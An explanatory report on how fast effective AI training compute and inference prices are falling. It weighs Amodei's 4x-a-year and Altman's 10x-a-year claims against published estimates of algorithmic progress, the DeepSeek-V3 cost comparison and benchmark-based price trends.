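# How fast AI lab leaders say effective compute is growing

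## What is effective compute, and how is its growth measured?

Effective compute combines the amount of arithmetic used to train an AI model with the efficiency of the training methods. Leaders of the largest AI companies have made public claims about how fast related quantities change. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, guessed in January 2025 that the cost of training a model to a given level falls about 4x a year. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, wrote a month later that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about 10x a year. In late 2026, the chief scientists of both companies published curves of how well their internal models predict text. These figures measure different things, so comparing them requires some definitions.

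### Compute, loss and scaling laws

Training a language model means adjusting its parameters, the billions of internal numbers that determine its output, until it predicts text well. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common approximation is C ≈ 6ND, where C is training compute, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. *Training compute of frontier AI models* (2024), by the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI used 3 × 10²³ FLOP for GPT-3 in 2020 and 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, released in March 2023.

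In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict each next token in a very large body of text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the resulting base model predicts text it has not seen. It is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next token. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would score 0.69, and one that gave each 10% would score 2.3, so lower is better. OpenAI reports this loss under the name log-perplexity.

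A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's loss from its size, data or training compute. Loss falls smoothly as compute grows, with diminishing returns. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei gave the example that a model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40%, and a $100 million model 60%.

Better methods shift this curve, and Amodei calls the size of the shift a compute multiplier. With a 2x multiplier, a company gets the 40% model for $5 million instead of $10 million. Amodei wrote that every frontier company regularly finds small multipliers of about 1.2x, sometimes one of 2x, and occasionally one of 10x. If their gains multiplied fully, one 2x multiplier and three of 1.2x would give about 3.5x, but separate improvements often overlap. These improvements accumulate into algorithmic progress, which is the fall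 over time in the training compute needed for a fixed performance. By convention, it includes better data as well as better algorithms, so filtering junk out of training text counts too.

### Physical compute times efficiency

Effective compute puts the two sources of improvement into one number:

effective compute = physical training compute × efficiency gained since a baseline year

Suppose a company trains its best model with 10²⁵ FLOP. A year later it uses 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and its researchers have found methods that reach any given loss with a third of the compute. Physical compute has grown 4x and efficiency 3x, so effective compute has grown 12x. A team still using the old methods would need 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model. The factors multiply because the company uses more compute and gets more out of each unit. A second year at the same pace would bring the total to 144x.

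Outsiders can estimate the physical factor fairly well. In its *Trends in AI* dashboard, last updated on November 5, 2026, Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020 (90% confidence interval 4x to 6x), doubling every 5.2 months. Training compute increased 67-fold in 34 months from GPT-3 to GPT-4, or about 4.4x a year, which fits the trend.

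The efficiency factor is harder to measure, partly because the definition assumes that an improvement saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, also fits the definition poorly. Epoch AI explained in a February 2026 newsletter that distillation lets developers reach an existing level of capability with much less compute, but does not let a company that has never trained above 10²⁵ FLOP reach new levels of capability with the same 10²⁵ FLOP. The apparent saving also depends on excluding the compute used to train the larger model.

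### Four quantities that public claims run together

The same company can illustrate all four. Its training efficiency rose 3x, measured in FLOP rather than dollars. Suppose hardware price-performance, the number of operations a dollar buys, rose 1.5x over the year, close to the 1.49x a year that Epoch AI has measured for AI chips since 2023. Reproducing last year's model then takes 3x fewer operations and costs 4.5x less. Total effective compute grew 12x because the company also bought 4x the compute, which took about 2.7x the money at the improved price-performance.

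Price at fixed capability is what a user pays for a given level of performance. Besides the company's other three numbers, it depends on how large the model is, how cheaply the company can run it and how much profit the company takes. Epoch AI found that this price has fallen by between 9x and 900x a year, depending on the level of performance chosen.

Mixing dollars with FLOP can lead to double counting. Amodei includes new generations of hardware among the things that shift the curve. Multiplying a cost saving that includes better hardware by the growth in physical compute counts the better chips twice, because they are one of the reasons physical compute grew. In Epoch AI's figures, training costs are rising 3.5x a year and chips' compute per dollar is rising 1.49x. Multiplied together, these give 5.2x, close to the 5x growth in compute, although the chip figure covers only the years since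 2023.

### Matching AlexNet with less compute

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) was an early attempt to isolate training efficiency. The two OpenAI researchers studied image classification, not language. Their baseline was AlexNet, the 2012 program that set off the wave of interest in neural networks. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, their copy of AlexNet had the right label among its top five guesses 79.1% of the time. They then counted the training operations that later designs, mostly taken from public code and only lightly tuned, needed to reach the same accuracy. They calculated each count by multiplying operations per image, images per pass through the data, and number of passes.

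By 2019 the best design, EfficientNet-b0, needed 22 times fewer passes and half as many operations per pass, so it used 44 times less compute in all. The required compute halved about every 16 months, which means efficiency grew 1.68x a year. Over the same period, Moore's law, the historical trend in hardware efficiency, would have given an 11x improvement.

The 44x depends on some small choices. The original AlexNet recipe ran for 90 passes over the training data but had almost reached its final accuracy after 62, and stopping the count there would have cut the gain to 30x. Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the schedule by which the newer models adjust their parameters, and this alone often raised measured efficiency by 2x to 4x. The choice of task matters even more. On a translation benchmark, they found that the compute needed fell 61-fold in three years, halving about every six months.

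All of these numbers measure catch-up progress, which is how fast the compute needed to match an already achieved capability falls. Hernandez and Brown thought this understated total progress, because nobody had counted how much compute the methods of 2011 would have needed to match AlexNet, and that amount might have been enormous.

They also used the term effective compute in roughly its present sense, asking how far one would have had to scale up 2012 models to reach 2018 capabilities. Over those years, the compute in the largest training runs grew 300,000x, and efficiency on the AlexNet test improved 25x. Multiplying the two gives a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute. They called this part of the paper more speculative than the rest, which is reasonable because it applies an efficiency gain measured on image recognition to game-playing and language systems.

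### Fitting a trend to language models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, did the equivalent for language with statistics instead of new training runs. They collected the loss, size, training data and publication date of about 231 models from 2012 to 2023, all tested on Wikipedia text or on the Penn Treebank, an older benchmark. Their starting point was a scaling law that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues had published in 2022:

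L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, and E is the part of it that no amount of training can remove. The second term is the error from having a finite number of parameters, N, and the third is the error from having a finite amount of data, D. A, B and the exponents α and β are fitted constants. If β is 0.37, for example, doubling the data cuts the third term by about 23%.

They then add time to the formula by replacing N and D with an effective model size and an effective amount of data. Each equals the real quantity multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the calendar year. If a 2022 model has a lower loss than a 2018 model of the same size trained on the same amount of data, they attribute the difference to algorithmic progress. The growth rates that best fit all the models together give two doubling times, T_N for effective model size and T_D for effective data.

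Because compute is proportional to model size (N) times data (D), the growth rates of effective model size and effective data add: 1/T_C = 1/T_N + 1/T_D, where T_N and T_D are their doubling times and T_C is the doubling time of effective compute at constant physical compute. For example, if effective model size doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12, then over 24 months model size would double once and data twice. Effective compute would therefore double three times, or once every 8 months.

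Ho and colleagues tried around 90 variants of the formula and judged them by how well each predicted models left out of the fit. Their main estimate was that required compute halved about every 8 months, or 2.8x a year. In the March 2024 preprint, the 95% confidence interval ran from 5 to 14 months, or 5.3x down to 1.8x a year. The version published at the NeurIPS conference kept the main estimate but gave a 90% interval of about 2 to 22 months, or 64x down to 1.5x a year. The interval widened because they recalculated it with updated data, and they advised scepticism about the very fast end.

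Multiplying the central estimate of efficiency growth by the 5x annual growth in physical compute implies that effective compute grows about 14x a year. The conference version's interval for efficiency gives a range of 7x to 320x, which doesn't account for error in the physical compute trend or for the different years the two estimates cover.

A deeper objection is to the assumption that efficiency depends only on the date. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) points out that some companies have better methods than others in the same year, and that they choose how much data to use with those methods in mind. If companies with better methods also use more data, the fit attributes some of the gains from methods to data and underestimates progress. If companies with weaker methods compensate by using more data, the fit overestimates progress.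 In Whitfill's simulations, a true rate of 45% a year was estimated as 16.5% in the first case and 93% in the second.

Whitfill also gave a reason to suspect that the estimate overstates progress. Experiments that hold methods fixed put β at about 0.37, while the fit by Ho and colleagues put it near 0.04. The estimated rate of progress in data efficiency is the yearly improvement divided by β, so a β that is nine times too small makes progress look nine times too fast. If the same correction applied to the whole estimate, the halving time would rise from 8 months to six years. In Epoch AI's February 2026 newsletter, one of the paper's authors called this argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

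The ninefold correction is probably too large. The experiments estimated β in a formula that includes the floor E, which the preferred model of Ho and colleagues leaves out. Omitting E weakens the fitted effects of both data and time, so much of the distortion should cancel in the ratio of the two. Ho and colleagues reported that restoring E did not change their doubling times. The selection problem remains, and nobody knows which way it biases the result. Whitfill described the ninefold correction as a first-pass estimate.

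Scale is the other weak point. The fitted trend implies that better methods from 2014 to 2023 had the same effect as using 22,000 times more compute, but Ho and colleagues noted that no comparison in their data shows a saving near that size. Some gains are scale-dependent, meaning their size changes with the amount of training compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports experiments at about 10¹⁵ FLOP, tiny by current standards, in which all the tested innovations together reduced the compute needed by only about 7.9x compared with an older type of network. A single yearly rate therefore describes models near the frontier better than small ones.

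The 2.8x also covers only pretraining. It excludes gains from later training, including the reinforcement learning that teaches models to reason step by step, which Amodei described in January 2025 as a new focus of scaling.

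## What did Amodei claim in January 2025, and is 4x a year about right?

In an essay published on January 29, 2025, Amodei claimed that training a model to a given level of capability had been getting about 4x cheaper every year. The claim was part of his defence of US export controls on AI chips, after the Chinese company DeepSeek came close to matching the best American models at a much lower reported training cost. He argued that, given this trend, somebody was due to produce a cheap model. Evidence since then suggests that 4x is reasonable for pretraining costs at a leading company. It is probably too high for small models, and too low for the speed at which other developers catch up with an existing benchmark score.

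### What the guess includes

In his January 2025 essay, Amodei started from Hernandez and Brown's 2020 figure of 1.68x a year. He wrote that progress had probably sped up since then, and that the older figure left out hardware and how efficiently companies use it. "I'd guess the number today is maybe ~4x/year," he wrote. The essay offers no data for this, only a link to another estimate. In an interview with ChinaTalk the next month, he again described a 4x yearly fall in cost, "roughly that, give or take".

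Amodei's account of how often companies find compute multipliers makes 4x a year sound easy. Two 2x improvements would be enough, or about eight of 1.2x, and a single 10x improvement would cover 20 months. But improvements overlap. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested a set of changes whose separate gains multiply to 21.7x, and found that together they gave only 7.9x. With that much overlap, a company would need about eleven 1.2x improvements to reach 4x, or nearly one a month.

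It is unclear how much of the 4x comes from better chips. Amodei faulted the 1.68x figure for leaving hardware out, which suggests that his guess includes it. If so, dividing 4x by 1.49x, Epoch AI's measure of yearly growth in chips' compute per dollar, leaves 2.7x a year for software, close to Ho and colleagues' 2.8x. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) uses a slower hardware trend of 1.3x a year, which would leave 3.1x.

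Byrnes also warned against trusting this kind of agreement, because similar figures can measure different things. He compared three well-known ones. The 2.8x a year from Ho and colleagues measures training operations, Amodei's 4x measures training cost, and the figure of about 3x from *The Price of Progress*, a 2025 paper, measures the price users pay. They imply similar halving times of 8, 6 and 7.5 months, respectively.

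Byrnes specifically objects that the 4x may count some gains twice. Suppose a company gets 60% of the theoretical speed out of its chips. It buys more chips, which are harder to coordinate, and the rate drops to 40% until its engineers bring it back to 60%. The company could reasonably call this a 1.5x multiplier, but an outsider sees only more chips running at the same 60%. Anyone who multiplies that growth in compute by 1.5 counts the recovery twice. A reader who replied to Byrnes listed published rates of 30% for a 2019 system and 38–43% for Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024, so the net gain from better chip use has been small. Byrnes, who has never trained a language model, presented the idea as a guess, and it is unknown whether Anthropic counts such recoveries as multipliers.

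Amodei also had a stake in the answer, because Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and he wanted tighter export controls. A faster normal trend would make DeepSeek's achievement less remarkable and weaken the case that the controls had failed.

### Why cheaper training does not mean fewer chips

Amodei's policy argument depends less on the exact rate. He wrote that when training gets cheaper, companies put the savings into smarter models because those are worth so much more. A company with $100 million to spend that finds a way to double its training efficiency will still spend the full amount and get a better model than it had planned. On this argument, American companies would adopt DeepSeek's methods and keep buying as many chips as they could afford.

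Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to require millions of chips and to arrive most likely in 2026 or 2027. He thought export controls could stop China from getting millions of chips, even if they could not stop it from getting tens of thousands. He argued that smugglers can hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $100 billion.

The premise about spending fits Epoch AI's estimate that training costs have been rising 3.5x a year, which would be unlikely if companies were pocketing their savings. The rate of algorithmic progress doesn't show whether the controls can be enforced.

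### Was DeepSeek-V3 on trend?

DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on a pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3. Amodei compared V3's cost with that of leading American models from about a year earlier, including Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On a 4x trend, he expected a model of the same quality to cost 3x to 4x less by the time V3 came out. V3 was also weaker, which he estimated as a 2x difference on the scaling curve, so a model as good as V3 would have cost half as much as Sonnet even with the older methods. Multiplying the two gives 6x to 8x, and Amodei wrote that it would be "totally normal" for V3 to cost about 8x less.

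The dates in the essay imply a smaller saving. Amodei described V3 as close to American models that were 7 to 10 months older. At 4x a year, costs fall by 2.2x to 3.2x over that period. Multiplying by the 2x for quality gives an expected saving of 4.5x to 6.3x.

DeepSeek reported spending $5.58 million on V3's final training run. Analysts at the bank BofA called the figure misleading, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, because it leaves out research, experiments and data. It can still be set against the cost of training another single model. Amodei said only that Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's", and the result depends on what that means:

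| Assumed cost of Sonnet | Saving with V3 | Against Amodei's 6x to 8x | Yearly rate implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 3.6x | well below | 2.3x |
| $30 million | 5.4x | slightly below | 4.0x |
| $50 million | 9.0x | slightly above | 8.3x |

The last column assumes a gap of 8.5 months, the middle of Amodei's range, and keeps the 2x for quality. Amodei concluded that DeepSeek was on trend at best and probably not even that. With an expected saving of 8x, his conclusion holds if Sonnet cost less than about $45 million.

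The implied rate depends as much on the 2x allowance for V3 being weaker than Sonnet as on the price. Amodei gave no measurement to support the 2x, though he thought it generous to DeepSeek. If V3 had been as good as Sonnet, the implied rates would be 6x, 11x and 22x a year, so the comparison is too imprecise to confirm a rate of 4x. Sonnet's training cost tens of millions of dollars, which refutes the popular claim that DeepSeek had done for $6 million what cost American companies billions. Amodei added that DeepSeek reportedly owned 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips, worth about $1 billion, so the two countries' companies differed much less in total spending than the $6 million suggested.

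### Catching up is faster than leading

DeepSeek was reaching a level that other companies had already reached, so the relevant trend is catch-up progress. Frontier progress means better methods improving the best models for a given amount of compute. Catch-up progress can be faster because followers can use distillation and already know the goal is achievable. It is also easier to measure, since measuring frontier progress would require retraining this year's best model with last year's methods, which nobody does.

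Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, combined Epoch AI's compute estimates with scores on an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each of a series of scores, Scher took the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line to estimate how fast the compute needed fell between 2023 and 2025. The median rate was 16x a year. An average weighted toward the scores with better data was 57x, which Scher rounded to 60x.

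Individual lines ranged from 2x a year to about 30,000x. The steepest began with Grok 3, a model from Elon Musk's xAI that used an enormous amount of compute. About a week later, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same score with far less. The line was so steep because xAI had been less efficient, not because the field had made years of progress in a week. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that the whole result depended on Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1. Scher reran the analysis without them, and the weighted average fell to 44x while the median stayed at 16x. Shah withdrew that objection but still thought the method overestimated progress, since developers increasingly tune models to do well on benchmarks. He agreed that 3x was too low for catch-up progress.

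Shah also pointed out that newer models often do more computation when answering, as Scher's own example shows. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed Qwen2.5-72B, which the company had released about seven and a half months earlier, and took roughly a tenth of the compute to train. That is a rate of about 40x a year. But the newer model writes much longer answers and costs more to run, so Alibaba reduced training compute partly by using more compute to answer. After weighing other evidence, Scher estimated overall catch-up progress at 20x a year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x.

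If catch-up progress is 16x a year, Amodei judged DeepSeek too favorably. Costs would fall 7x over 8.5 months, or 14x with the allowance for quality, and V3 would be behind the trend at every price in the table. But 16x is probably too high a rate to expect of V3, because it includes gains from the later stages of training, and V3 had very little later-stage training.

Anson Ho, the lead author of the 2.8x estimate, reviewed the literature for Epoch AI in February 2026. The estimates, including their error ranges, ran from 1.1x to 300x a year. Ho called the evidence "pretty shoddy" but thought it pointed to several-fold progress, and gave a best guess of 10x with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x. One of the cleaner comparisons used gpt-oss-20b, a small model that OpenAI released in 2025 and trained with about as much compute as GPT-3 used in 2020. It did much better than GPT-3 on MMLU, a multiple-choice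 test of knowledge, and the improvement implied 2x to 5x a year.

Ho's 10x doesn't contradict Amodei's 4x, because it includes post-training, the stages that follow pretraining. In his essay, Amodei treated reinforcement learning as a separate source of progress. Anthropic has informally estimated post-training gains at 3x a year in its safety policy, without giving its reasoning. Multiplying that by about 3x for pretraining gives 9x, close to Ho's guess.

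### Small models give lower numbers

Experiments avoid having to compare companies whose methods are secret. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one public training recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025. The earliest recipe was GPT-2's, and the earliest text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025, the text came from the whole web, filtered by a program trained to recognise useful pages. Patel and Han trained small models on different combinations of recipe and text, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

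Better data reduced the compute needed by 12.0x and better models by 3.7x. The two kinds of improvement were mostly independent, so together they reduced it by about 44x over six years, or 1.9x a year. A rate of 4x a year would have produced a gain of about 4,100x over the same period.

This is a low estimate for a frontier company. GPT-4 used two million times more compute than the largest of these models, and public recipes leave out companies' unpublished methods. Patel and Han also noted that much research on model design is meant to keep very large training runs from breaking down, which brings little benefit in a small run. The data result may instead be too high, because careful filtering probably helps large models less. A small model can learn only a limited amount from its training text, while a large one can absorb plenty of mediocre text.

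Byrnes made a similar comparison in dollars. OpenAI spent about $43,000 on training GPT-2 in 2019. By early 2026, nanochat, a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, could train a model that matched GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73. The cost fell about 600x in seven years, or 2.5x a year, and that includes the gains from cheaper hardware and better data. At 4x a year, it would have fallen to less than $3. But Amodei's figure was for "today", and he thought progress had sped up, so a slower average since 2019 doesn't refute it.

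### Does the saving depend on scale?

Small experiments may also give low estimates because some methods help more as compute grows. Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, the older network it replaced. The gap between them was 7.9x at an easy target for loss and 29x at a harder one. They extrapolated this widening gap to the compute of leading models in 2023 and included the other improvements they had studied. This gave a total gain of 3,360x since 2012, or 2.1x a year.

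On a logarithmic scale, the switch to transformers and a 2022 correction to the balance between model size and training data account for 88% of that gain. Both help more at larger scale. This is a long extrapolation, because the largest model in the experiments had only 29 million parameters. If it is roughly right, much of what looks like a steady stream of discoveries is the growing benefit of two old ones as companies add compute.

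The measured rate then depends on which algorithm is the baseline. A company might adopt mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each token, and afterwards only add compute. Its measured efficiency would rise by about 63% a year against an LSTM but stay at a constant 2x against an ordinary transformer. If Anthropic used an old baseline, part of Amodei's 4x would come from larger training runs and would disappear if those runs stopped growing.

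Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, replied that AI companies probably remeasure their progress every few months. Once the baseline includes transformers, the growing advantage of transformers over LSTMs no longer counts as new progress. The only remaining distortion comes from the growth in compute between measurements.

Davidson illustrated this with invented numbers. A company trains its 2025 model with 10²⁵ FLOP and its 2026 model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Matching the newer model with the 2025 methods would have taken 10²⁶ FLOP, so the company reports a gain of about 3.3x. To remove the effect of scale, it would test the 2026 methods at 10²⁵ FLOP. If the 2025 methods needed 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match the result, the gain at constant compute would be 2.5x. The effect of scale is far smaller here than in a comparison that goes back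 to 2012.

Davidson is guessing at how companies measure progress, and he asked them to publish data that would show whether he is right. But his guess fits Amodei's definition of a compute multiplier, which compares a new idea with the company's existing curve. Old discoveries are therefore unlikely to account for most of the 4x.

### A later figure from Amodei

In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, a February 2026 episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, Amodei estimated that coding models were speeding up Anthropic's work by perhaps 15–20% in total, up from about 5% six months earlier. He expected the effect to keep growing. If the whole speed-up went into finding better training methods, a rate of 4x a year would become 4.9x to 5.3x, a modest increase.

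## Does the cost of using a given level of AI fall tenfold a year?

In his February 2025 essay *Three Observations*, Altman wrote that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about 10x every year. He compared this with Moore's law, which he gave as a doubling every 18 months, or 1.6x a year. Outside estimates range from under 2x to 900x a year. Those that follow the cheapest model able to reach a given test score are mostly 5x or more, so 10x is a sensible round number for a customer who keeps switching models, although Altman's own example doesn't fit it.

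### The 150x example

Altman wrote that the price per token fell about 150x from GPT-4 in early 2023 to GPT-4o in mid-2024. List prices fell much less. OpenAI's *GPT-4* price page lists GPT-4 at $30 per million input tokens (the text a user sends) and $60 per million output tokens (the text the model writes). GPT-4o cost $5 and $15, so the price fell 6x for input and 4x for output. A second version of GPT-4, which could handle longer documents, cost twice as much, according to Microsoft's *Introducing GPT-4 in Azure OpenAI Service* (2023). Measured from that version, the price fell 12x for input and 8x for output.

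The ratio fits a different model. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o mini* (2024) announced a small model at $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens, which are 1/200 and 1/100 of GPT-4's prices. A customer who sends four tokens for every one received would pay exactly 1/150 as much, so Altman probably had GPT-4o mini in mind. The newsletter item *Mini but Mighty* reported that OpenAI had described the model as roughly the size of Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.

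GPT-4o mini was arguably at GPT-4's level. It did better on a coding test, and people preferred its answers in chatbot comparisons, though it scored 82% on the knowledge test MMLU, against 86% for GPT-4. But the price fell 150x in the 16 months between the two releases, which is 43x a year. At 10x a year, it would have fallen only 22x.

In his January 2025 essay, Amodei wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released 15 months after GPT-4, beat it on almost all benchmarks at about a tenth of the price, a fall of about 6x a year. He didn't say how he had combined input and output prices. At Epoch AI's standard mix of three input tokens to one output token, GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens and Sonnet cost $6, a fall of 4.3x a year. But Sonnet was the better model, so the price of GPT-4's level of performance fell faster than either figure.

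### Bigger claims since then

At a Federal Reserve conference in July 2025, Altman said that the cost of each "unit of intelligence" had fallen "by more than a factor of 10 each year for the last five years" (Lichtenberg 2025, *‘Intelligence too cheap to meter’ is AI’s next frontier, Sam Altman says*). That is a fall of more than 100,000x over five years. GPT-3 cost $60 per million tokens in 2020, so the same level of performance would need to cost less than $0.0006 by 2025. The lowest input price in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a study of prices up to early 2026, is $0.01, so the claim fails for GPT-3's level. Nobody can test the claim over five years for higher levels, because no model on sale in 2020 could reach them.

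Altman made an even larger claim at a BlackRock conference in March 2026. He said that getting the same answer to a hard problem had become about 1,000x cheaper between OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, and GPT-5.4, according to Rev's transcript, *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit*. He put the gap at 16 months but was unsure. It was 18 months if counted from the o1 preview in September 2024, which works out to a 100x drop per year. A week earlier, OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, had said that the cost of running a state-of-the-art model fell 100-fold in 18 months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI Chairman Said AI Model Costs Fell 100-Fold in 18 Months* (2026). That is about 22x a year.

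Altman did not say which problem he meant or how OpenAI had measured the saving. He introduced the figure by remarking that people cite "whatever amazing statistic they like" about efficiency, which is a good reason to be cautious about any single comparison. The first reasoning models were also new and expensive, so there was a lot of waste to remove.

### Why prices fall faster than training costs

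Amodei argued that improvements in training also make models cheaper to run. Better methods let a smaller model reach the same performance, and a smaller model needs fewer operations per token. But these methods save less compute in running a model than in training it. When a company balances model size against training data, size grows with the square root of training compute, so a 4x saving in training compute means a model about half as large. Even if all of Amodei's 4x a year came from better methods, it would explain only about 2x of Altman's 10x.

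Other factors can account for the remaining 5x. Developers can distil a large model into a small one, or train a small model on far more text than usual, which makes training more expensive but every later use cheaper. Newer chips do more work per dollar. Better serving software also lowers costs. In speculative decoding, for example, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all at once. Companies can also accept lower profits, especially when competitors sell something similar.

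The price of using AI can fall sharply without a new model. On July 30, 2026, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its cheapest model in that series, by 80%, to $0.20 per million input tokens. In OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026), its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, wrote that recent engineering work had cut serving costs by 20% and made token generation over 15% more efficient. Even if those savings were separate and both applied to Luna, they would lower costs by only about 1.4x, while the price fell 5x, and Friar didn't explain the difference.

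### Price per token and cost per task

Customers pay per token, so the cost of finished work also depends on how many tokens it takes. Reasoning models use many more tokens, and a 10x lower price per token saves nothing if a model needs 10x as many. Friar wrote that the right measure is the cost of a successful outcome, including retries, errors and human oversight.

The number of tokens needed for a given task can also fall. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* compares two OpenAI models that scored about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December. Changes to the software around a model can reduce token use too. Friar reported that better handling of context and earlier reasoning raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on a set of puzzles from 13.3% to 38.3%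 with one-sixth as many output tokens, without any change to the model itself.

### The cheapest match for GPT-4

Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI made the best-known estimate in *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025). They used each new record score on six benchmarks as a threshold. For each threshold, they fitted a price trend to the models that met it at a new lowest price, much as Scher did with training compute.

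Their rates range from 9x to 900x a year, with a median of 50x. Even for the same starting model, the rate varies widely with the choice of test. Every row below starts from GPT-4 at $37.50 per million tokens, and the yearly rates come from the ends of the fitted lines.

| Test | Last and cheapest match for GPT-4 | Price per million tokens | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | Gemini 2.0 Flash, February 2025 | $0.18 | 16x |
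| HumanEval (coding) | Llama 3.1 8B, July 2024 | $0.10 | 36x |
| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science) | Phi 4, December 2024 | $0.12 | 40x |
| MATH level 5 (advanced mathematics) | Phi 4, December 2024 | $0.12 | 72x |
| Chatbot Arena (human preferences) | Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, October 2024 | $0.07 | 77x |

These models match GPT-4 on one test but may not match it overall. Llama 3.1 8B equalled GPT-4's 67% on HumanEval but scored 71% on MMLU, 15 points below GPT-4. A customer with varied work could not have replaced GPT-4 with it, so the faster rates overstate how quickly the price of GPT-4's overall performance fell. Developers may also have tuned small models to the tests, as Cottier and colleagues acknowledged.

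### Pricing the whole test

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, a paper first released in November 2025, multiplied the tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price any provider charged for them. They then fitted this formula:

log(cost of running the test) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time

The logit, ln(score/(1 − score)), stretches scores near 0% and 100%, where each further point is harder to gain or lose. β₂ is the yearly change in log cost at a fixed score. For example, a value of −1.67 means costs fall by a factor of e^1.67, or 5.3, each year. The main results exclude any model that scored lower and cost more than an earlier one.

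On GPQA Diamond, the price fell 5.3x a year (90% confidence interval 2.4x to 11.5x), and on a set of competition mathematics problems it fell 11.7x (5.3x to 25.9x). On SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on real software problems, it fell 4.7x, but with only 13 data points the interval ran from a price rise to a 32x fall. Altman's 10x is within all three intervals.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues gave three reasons for finding lower rates than Cottier and colleagues:

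- They counted every token a model used, which matters most for reasoning models.
- Their data ran from April 2024 to November 2025 and so missed the technology's first years, when prices may have fallen unusually fast.
- They had almost ten times as many models per benchmark.

The second reason is doubtful. When Cottier and colleagues dropped all data from before 2024, their median rate of price decline rose from 50x to 200x a year, so prices did not fall fastest in the early years. The first reason is stronger, because they excluded reasoning models. For the models they included, the cost of whole tests fell almost as fast as the price per token. Costs per task can also fall very quickly on other tests. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months* reports a decline equivalent to about 64x a year. In that paper, the cost of matching GPT-4 on a set of unusual coding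 problems fell over 400x, from about $0.60 to $0.0014.

To isolate the effect of better algorithms, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues looked only at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of running them. Among these models, the price of a given level of performance fell 4.6x a year on GPQA Diamond and 4.7x on the mathematics problems. Removing the effect of cheaper hardware left a fall of about 3x a year, which includes gains from distillation.

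The hardware correction was slightly too large. The paper's source found that performance per dollar improves by 30% a year, which the paper treated as a 30% fall in cost. The correct fall is 23%, which gives an estimate of about 3.6x instead of 3x. A bigger weakness is the choice of models. With all open-weight models included, the fall on GPQA Diamond was only 1.2x a year before any correction, which leaves no algorithmic progress once hardware is accounted for. Restricting the data to the best offers makes sense for a customer who shops around, but the 3x estimate applies only to those offers.

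The rate also depends on the level of performance. Costs fell 31x a year for the highest band of GPQA scores but only 1.7x for the lowest. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, defines a similar measure as the least spending needed for a model to reach a target score. A single yearly rate would describe the fall in costs well only if each new generation of models made every score cheaper by the same factor.

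Costs have risen, however, for customers who always want the best model. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues found that the cost of running frontier models on these tests rose 3x to 18x a year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer.

### Prices in 2026

The newest estimates differ on whether the fall has continued. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, published in September 2026, David Roodman and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI put the fall at 13x year over year. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) gives a far lower figure, using a hedonic index, which separates changes in price from changes in quality. From January 2025 to July 2026, the logarithm of individual models' posted prices fell by 0.07 a year. Quality-adjusted prices per token fell about seven times as fast, which works out to a fall of about 1.6x a year. The index did not fall from January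 to July 2026.

Part of the gap probably comes from which prices each estimate uses. A regression across the models on sale tracks the typical price at a given quality, so one very cheap new model barely changes it, but that model can sharply change an estimate based on the cheapest offer as soon as it is released.

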